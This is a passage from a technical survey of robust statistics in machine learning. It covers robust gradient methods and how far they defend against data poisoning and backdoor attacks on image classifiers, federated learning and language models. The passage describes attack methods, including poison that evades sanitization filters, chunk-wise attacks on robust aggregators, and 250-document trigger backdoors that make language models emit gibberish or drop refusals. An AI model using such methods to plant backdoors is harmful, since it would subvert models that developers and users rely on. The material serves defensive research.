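The 2026 sample size beats the last row only when d is above 1/ε², which is 400 here but 10,000 at 1% corruption.

Adil and colleagues also give evidence that an efficient algorithm's error must depend on κ when it has few points. An efficient statistical query algorithm with error well below s√(εκ) needs queries that take roughly d² points to answer. Once εκ exceeds a constant, tests based on low-degree polynomials suggest that an efficient method needs about the smaller of dε²κ² and ε²d² points to do much better than always predicting zero. In 10,000 dimensions, with ε = 0.1 and κ = 100, both expressions equal one million.

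Sum-of-squares methods achieve error below √ε when the inputs' higher moments have certified bounds. *Robust Linear Regression* achieves error s·ε^(3/4) if the noise doesn't depend on the inputs. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) extends such results to all sub-Gaussian inputs, without the dependence on κ that faster methods have. *Robust Regression Revisited* described √ε as the barrier for fast algorithms.

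### Can the gradient spread stay bounded?

Every bound in this section is a multiple of σ, so the results are independent of dimension only if σ is. In linear classification, each gradient is the input multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so σ is at most the spread of the inputs, whatever the parameters are. But that spread can grow with dimension when features are correlated. If each of d features has variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.01, the variance in the direction (1, …, 1) is 1 + 0.01(d − 1). That makes σ about 1.4 for 100 features, 10 for 10,000 and 100 for a million. The error bound σ√ε then grows roughly as √d, the same rate as for the estimators that preceded the 2016 algorithms.

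In models with several layers, σ can also grow during training. Suppose a model multiplies the input by a matrix V and then takes the inner product with a vector u. The gradient with respect to V is proportional to u, so if training makes u ten times longer, the gradients for V spread ten times as widely for the same prediction errors. The bound on σ must also hold at any parameters the learner might reach, because the adversary influences its path through the corrupted data.

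Diakonikolas and colleagues reported that the assumption appeared to hold on their data sets. They also noted that real data often varies a lot in a few directions and only a little in many others, and wanted a version of Sever that could exploit this. Their theorem covers neural networks, but all their experiments used linear models. They suggested training a network on clean data to produce many nearly independent features, then running Sever on those features.

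The second condition of the theorem, on the average gradient, is hard to meet when a model has more parameters than training points. Such a model may fit every point exactly, including the corrupted ones. All the gradients and scores are then zero, so Sever stops without removing anything.

### Other uses, and where to start

The same substitution works in other training procedures. *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (2018) applies it when many machines each send a gradient and some are compromised. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) uses robust gradients in faster variants of descent. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) trains models to perform well on all distributions close to that of the training data, when part of that data is corrupted. The resulting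 excess loss is of order √ε times the product of the inliers' spread and the length of the best parameter vector.

For non-convex problems, a good starting point can make up for the weak general guarantee. In phase retrieval, which arises in X-ray crystallography, the task is to recover a signal u from measurements y = (a·u)² + noise, where a is a known random vector. Squaring loses the sign, so u and −u fit equally well and the loss is not convex. But the loss is strongly convex near u and near −u, and robust gradient descent converges from any starting point within |u|/9 of either. *Robust Gradient Descent for Phase Retrieval* (2024) supplied the descent stage, but finding a starting point when the adversary can corrupt both a and y took exponential time.

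Das and Batra (2026), in *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption*, found one in polynomial time. Their method relies on the vectors y·a, whose variance is 15|u|⁴ + s² along u and 3|u|⁴ + s² in every perpendicular direction, where s is the standard deviation of the noise:

1. Estimate |u|² as the robust mean of the measurements y.
2. Set to zero any vector y·a that is much longer than order √d·|u|².
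3. Use a filter designed for robust principal component analysis to find the direction of largest variance, and scale it to length |u|.
4. Run gradient descent from there, with a robust mean of the gradients at each step.

If the cutoff in step 2 is too low, it distorts the direction of largest variance, and if it is too high, it leaves in outliers whose norms are too large for the filter to handle. With a number of points roughly proportional to d, the final error is of order s√ε/|u|. The corrupted fraction must be below a constant that shrinks as the noise grows relative to the signal.

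## Do the guarantees protect a model against poisoned training data?

A robust mean limits how much an attacker can worsen a model's average performance. It gives much weaker protection against an attacker who wants the model to misbehave on a few chosen inputs and work normally on the rest. Kamath lists data poisoning among the malicious causes of contaminated data, and poisoning attacks can have either goal. An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse on everything. A backdoor attack makes it misbehave only when the input carries a trigger, such as an altered pixel or an unusual phrase.

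### Linear classifiers

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much damage any untargeted attack could do to a given defence. The attacker sees n clean points, knows the defender's method, and adds εn points of its own, so at ε = 0.3 about 23% of the combined data set is poison. The defender discards every point that is too far from the average of its class, either in Euclidean distance or along the line joining the two class averages, and trains a support vector machine on the rest.

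The bound on the damage takes four steps:

1. With enough data and a penalty on large parameters, the test loss is close to the average loss on the clean training points.
2. Losses are never negative, so adding the poisoned points' losses to the total can only raise it.
3. The defender picks the parameters w that minimise this total. (This assumes that discarding some clean points makes little difference.) The damage is therefore at most the largest minimum that the attacker can force.
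4. For any w, that quantity is at most the average clean loss at w plus ε times the largest loss that any single allowed point has at w.

Every w gives a valid bound, so an algorithm can look for the w that gives the smallest one. It alternates between finding the worst allowed point for the current w and adjusting w to fit that point better. The points it finds form an actual attack, which shows how tight the bound is.

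The table gives classification errors. In the fourth column, the defender is assumed to know the true class averages. In the last column, the defender computes them from the poisoned data.

| Data | Poison added | Error without poison | Error, true averages known | Error, averages from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |
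| IMDB film reviews | 3% | 12% | 23% | not tested |

For the two image data sets, the 4% is the worst result among the attacks Steinhardt, Koh and Liang tried, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. When the defender had to estimate the class averages, the poisoned data shifted them to one side, which rotated the line between them and let points far outside the original region pass the test. With 5% poison or less, they could still certify both data sets.

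A robust mean would help with this problem because it limits how far the class averages can move. But it could not have protected the film-review classifier, because that attack succeeded even though the defender knew the averages exactly. The reviews have 89,527 features, one per word, and most are irrelevant to whether a review is positive. The two class averages are close together compared with the spread of the data, so the allowed region contains many harmful points.

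The certificate also has to be computed on clean data, so it can be used to compare defences in advance but not to certify a model trained on data of unknown quality. It doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

### Coordinated poison

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks that get past several common defences at once. The paper tests five rules for flagging suspicious points: distance from the class average, distance along the line between the averages, distance from the nearest neighbours, high training loss, and distance from the subspace in which the data mostly lies. Each rule discarded 5% of each class. With 3% poison, the error of a spam filter trained on Enron emails still rose from 3% to 24%, and the error on the film reviews from 12% to 29%. The attacks again had little effect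 on the handwritten digits.

The attacks worked because the poisoned points made one another harder to detect. Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker facing a two-class support vector machine can do as much damage with all the poison at just two locations as with it spread more widely. Every poisoned point then has close neighbours, so the neighbour rule does not flag it. To get past the loss rule, the attacker first chooses a bad model that fits the poison well and then places the poison so that training produces that model. A stronger penalty on large parameters, which ought to limit the influence of any one point, could make the defender more vulnerable, because the model then fitted the poisoned points less closely.

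These results don't contradict the theorems on filtering, since none of the five rules is a filter. The subspace rule comes closest, but it discards points that lie far from the directions in which the data varies most, while a filter looks for outliers along those directions. Sever, which does filter, had a worst error of 13.5% on the Enron emails at the same level of poison, although the two figures come from attacks tuned against different defences. Sever's theorem is too weak to explain that result, since its bound on the extra loss at 3% poison is about 0.42, before constants.

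### Backdoors in image classifiers

If poisoned examples share a trigger, the top eigenvector might reveal them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tested this in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training photographs for each of ten labels. When they added 250 images with a small mark and a false label, the trained network still classified 92% to 93% of ordinary images correctly, as a network trained on clean data does. In most cases, it also gave the false label to around 90% of new images with the mark.

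Their defence is one round of filtering on the network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that a late layer computes for each image:

1. Train the network on all the data.
2. For each label, score the representations of its images as the filter scores points, along the direction of largest variance.
3. Remove one and a half times as many images as the suspected number of poisoned ones, starting with the highest scores, and train again from scratch.

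The same test failed on the raw pixels because ordinary photographs differ too much from one another. Training amplifies the trigger because the mark reliably predicts the false label, so the network learns to represent it strongly.

In the eight main settings with 250 poisoned images, the defence missed none in four, at most 24 in three, and 57 in one. After retraining, the trigger worked about as rarely as on a clean network. The defence also removed at least 125 clean images per poisoned label, and as with other filters, these may come disproportionately from unusual groups.

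Tran and colleagues also tried the robust training methods of 2017 and 2018, including Sever, and found that they could not reliably detect the poisoned images. Those methods look for points that damage average performance, and a backdoor does not damage it.

### Why rare poison is hard to see

Tran and colleagues proved that the test works if the poisoned points' average lies at least √(6/ε)·σ from the clean average, where σ bounds the standard deviation of both the clean and the poisoned points in every direction. As in the certificate for means, the test detects poison only through the variance it adds, so a smaller poisoned group must lie farther from the clean data.

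| Poisoned share | Distance at which detection is guaranteed | Shift of the average at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ | 0.77σ |
| 5% | 11σ | 0.55σ |
| 1% | 24σ | 0.24σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ | 0.08σ |

Rare poisoned examples that escape detection add little error to a mean estimate, because they hardly change the average. They can still defeat a backdoor defense, since a small group of examples can be enough to teach the network the trigger.

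Poisoned data can also go undetected when clean data varies much more in some directions than in others. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that the top eigenvector of the representations often reflects ordinary differences between images, while the poison stands out only in a direction where clean images vary little. In its experiments, the spectral test failed with between about 64 and 256 poisoned images, although 64 were enough for the attack to begin working. With 125 poisoned images, the test made things worse by removing clean images and leaving the poisoned ones.

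Their defence, SPECTRE, first reduces the representations to a few dimensions. It then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data with the 2017 filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues, and rescales the data so that clean images vary equally in every direction. Finally, it removes the images with the highest quantum entropy scores. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after retraining.

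| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 83% | 0% |
| Two different pixels | 500 | 99% | 91% | 0% |
| Striped pattern | 500 | 98% | 98% | 0.4% |

Much of the improvement comes from the robust estimate of the covariance. Of 125 one-pixel images, using the scores alone detected none, rescaling by the ordinary covariance detected 51, and rescaling by the robust covariance detected 124.

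However, SPECTRE runs on far less data than its theorem requires. Robust covariance estimation needs about d²/ε² points, and the representations have 4,096 dimensions. At 5% poison, that is nearly seven billion images per label, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000. Even after a reduction to 20 dimensions, the theorem would require about 160,000. The results also depend heavily on how many dimensions SPECTRE keeps. Keeping 20 caught 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case, and keeping 100 caught 86.8% on average but 4% in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues' procedure for choosing the number automatically caught 98.2% on average and never less than 87.1%.

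### Later attacks on the spectral tests

Both defences depend on the poisoned examples forming a separate group inside the network, and later attacks have often avoided this. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that resemble their target class in the network's representation. Out of 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the spectral test flagged 135. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned, even though the researchers specified which class to check. In *Marksman Backdoor* (2022), where the attacker can choose any target class, the scores of 500 poisoned and 5,000 clean samples overlapped. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes such failures to the assumption that poisoned data lies far from clean data, which an attacker can violate.

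SPECTRE also has weaknesses. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on small synthetic data sets that stand in for larger ones. It detected the poison in a set derived from photographs of house numbers but not in one derived from CIFAR-10. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that SPECTRE alone fails when there are many poisoned images. The paper first removed the ones that were easier to detect, using a test based on the network's predictions, and SPECTRE then found more of the rest.

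Researchers now apply the spectral test to models that write or analyse computer code. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) notes that the test detects fixed and grammatical triggers well in simple code models, and extends the test to use several top directions instead of one. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) shows the need for a good test, since every attack the researchers configured succeeded 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

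### Training across many machines

In federated learning, many participants each compute an update to a shared model on their own data, and a server averages the updates. A malicious participant controls its whole update, so this setting matches the theory's adversary more closely than ordinary training does. A robust mean can replace the server's average. Computer scientists call this Byzantine robust aggregation, where "Byzantine" describes participants who may behave in any way.

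Early aggregators took a median or trimmed mean of each coordinate, with an error that grows as √(εd), where d is the number of parameters. This bound is of little use for a model with millions of parameters. Filters reduced the bound to order √ε, and in experiments they stopped the untargeted attacks known at the time.

Robust estimates of the mean update are hard to compute for large models. The covariance matrix of updates to a model with a million parameters has 10¹² entries, or about four terabytes at four bytes each. Practical versions therefore cut each update into chunks of, say, 1,000 coordinates and run the filter on each chunk separately.

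Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, showed that chunking brings back the factor of √d. The filter tolerates some extra variance to avoid discarding honest updates, and attackers can exploit this tolerance in every chunk at once. If the corrupted fraction is ε = 0.2 and the filter accepts any variance up to about 4.5σ², a threshold used in practice, the attackers can shift the average of each chunk by about 0.96σ. The chunks are perpendicular, so their squared errors add, and the total shift grows with the square root of the number of chunks. For a million parameters split into 1,000 chunks, it is about 30σ, whereas a filter on the whole vector would have limited it to 0.96σ.

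In several experiments with 20% malicious participants, this attack reduced the model's accuracy from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks reduced it by less than 5 percentage points. In the same study, the attack reached but did not exceed the theorem's limit in low dimensions, which supports the theory.

Choudhary and colleagues suspected that the bottleneck was fundamental. They proved that, for some data sets, a fast robust aggregator would also give a fast way to find the direction of largest variance. The best methods they knew for that took on the order of d³ or n²d steps. A reply came two years later from a group that included two of the same researchers. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, described a filter called RandEigen that works on whole vectors in about nd steps. It differs from the original filter in two ways:

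- It approximates the top eigenvector with a fast randomised method and never builds the covariance matrix.
- It stops when the variance has converged instead of when it falls below a fixed threshold, so the defender needn't know the clean variance in advance and an attacker has no fixed threshold to aim just under.

Quantum entropy scoring had reached a similar running time in 2019, but with a threshold that the user must supply.

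RandEigen countered all ten attacks in the tests, including the one that had defeated chunking. Above 8,000 dimensions, it was more than 300 times faster than the older filter. It lowered accuracy by at most 2 points when there was no attack. The proof covers corrupted fractions below 1/12 (about 0.083), but the experiments tested fractions up to 0.2.

Its error bound is a multiple of the clean updates' standard deviation in the direction where they vary most, and this standard deviation can grow with the size of the model. With 100 participants, a million parameters, and honest updates that vary equally in all directions with standard deviation 1, the formula for the top eigenvalue of random data puts it at about 101. The average of the honest updates would also be about 100 away from its true value, so the attackers add error in proportion to noise that was already there. Real updates usually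 vary mostly in a few directions, which makes the figure smaller.

Lee and colleagues point out that limiting the error at each step is not a complete defence, because an attack might move each update only slightly and still reach its goal over many steps. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* instead trains one model on everyone's data and repeatedly retrains a second from scratch on filtered data. The second model handles the inputs that an attacker might target. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, the second model does not learn the backdoor when the filter is SPECTRE.

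### Language models

Language models learn from text on the public web, which attackers can edit. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, so large models seemed hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. They trained models of four sizes from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250. They counted a backdoor as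 working if the trigger raised perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is, by at least 50, and the working backdoors raised it by more than 200.

The table shows 250 documents as a share of each model's training data. The last column gives the error a robust mean would have with that much corruption, ignoring constant factors.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Error of a robust mean, σ√ε |
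|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 0.006σ |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 0.003σ |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 0.002σ |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 0.001σ |

By the measure used in the theorems, the attack gets weaker as the model grows. The backdoor works equally well in all four.

Further experiments supported the finding. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed somewhat more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. In another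 experiment, they fine-tuned a chat model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, and the model behaved normally on inputs without the trigger, including those with a similar phrase.

Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data afterwards slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. They also tested only simple behaviours, and a complex one might need more poisoned examples.

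### Why an accurate average is compatible with a backdoor

The theorems on robust learning bound f̄, the average loss under the clean distribution. A model with a backdoor can behave identically to one without it on every input that lacks the trigger. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, f̄ is the same for both models, so no bound on f̄ can distinguish them. If the trigger occurs in one clean input in a million and raises the loss there by 10, f̄ rises by 0.00001, which is far too small an increase for any of the bounds to rule out.

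Robust gradient descent also bounds the error in the parameters, which limits how much the whole model can change. This bound is of order σ√ε/m, where m is the smallest curvature of f̄ in any direction, so it gives no protection when m is zero. This happens, for example, in a linear spam classifier with a feature for a word that no clean email contains. The gradient of an email's loss is a multiple of the input, so for clean emails it is always zero in that coordinate. The clean data therefore provides no curvature there, and m is zero. Unless the learner penalises large parameters, the poisoned emails alone determine the word's coefficient, however many clean emails there are.

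Filtering the gradients may not help either. If a share ε of the emails contains the word, they add variance of order ε in the word's coordinate, much less than the filter must allow in the widest direction. The filter therefore stops, and the average gradient is accurate to within the stated error.

This example shows how a fixed number of poisoned points can be enough, though Souly and colleagues have not established that the same mechanism operates in language models. They suggest that larger models also learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution by clean data.

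SPECTRE's rescaling is a partial answer, because it measures poison against the clean data's spread in each direction. But it becomes harder to use as the poison gets rarer. Poison made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If each token counts as a point, the spectral test guarantees detection at that share only if the poison lies at least about 1,900σ from the clean average. The rescaling also needs a robust covariance estimate, which in 4,096 dimensions would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ points, but the model trained on only 2.6 × 10¹¹ tokens.

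Applying a robust mean to the gradients at each step may be more promising, because one poisoned document makes up a much larger share of a batch than of the whole training set. Lee and colleagues observed that poisoned examples often have far larger gradients than clean ones. But this method needs a separate gradient for each document. For a batch of 1,000 documents and a model with 13 billion parameters, storing them in full would take about 52 terabytes.

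### When the guarantees are worth having

The theory is most useful against untargeted attacks by a sizeable minority, especially in federated learning, where the attacker controls whole vectors, the corrupted fraction may be 5% or 20%, and the harm is a shift in the average. A defence without a proof may work only until someone designs an attack around it, as happened to the five rules that Koh and colleagues tested. If a filter is run as the theorem requires, its guarantee holds against every attack, including ones nobody has thought of. The attack on chunking supports this, because it exploited a departure from the theorem's algorithm.

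Tools from robust statistics are useful against backdoors, but they come with no guarantee. The spectral tests removed many real backdoors, and SPECTRE's robust covariance found poison that an ordinary covariance missed. But their success depends on how the network represents the poison, and several attacks have made poisoned examples look like clean ones in that representation. A small certified error in the mean does not rule out a backdoor, because an attacker can plant one without increasing that error.

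The theorems assume an adversary who sees the data and the algorithm before choosing the corruption. But Souly and colleagues note that someone who poisons web pages has to choose the poison first, which gives the defender the advantage of being able to inspect both the data and the trained model afterwards. They recommend work on filtering data before training, on further training with clean data, and on methods for detecting or provoking hidden behaviour in a finished model.
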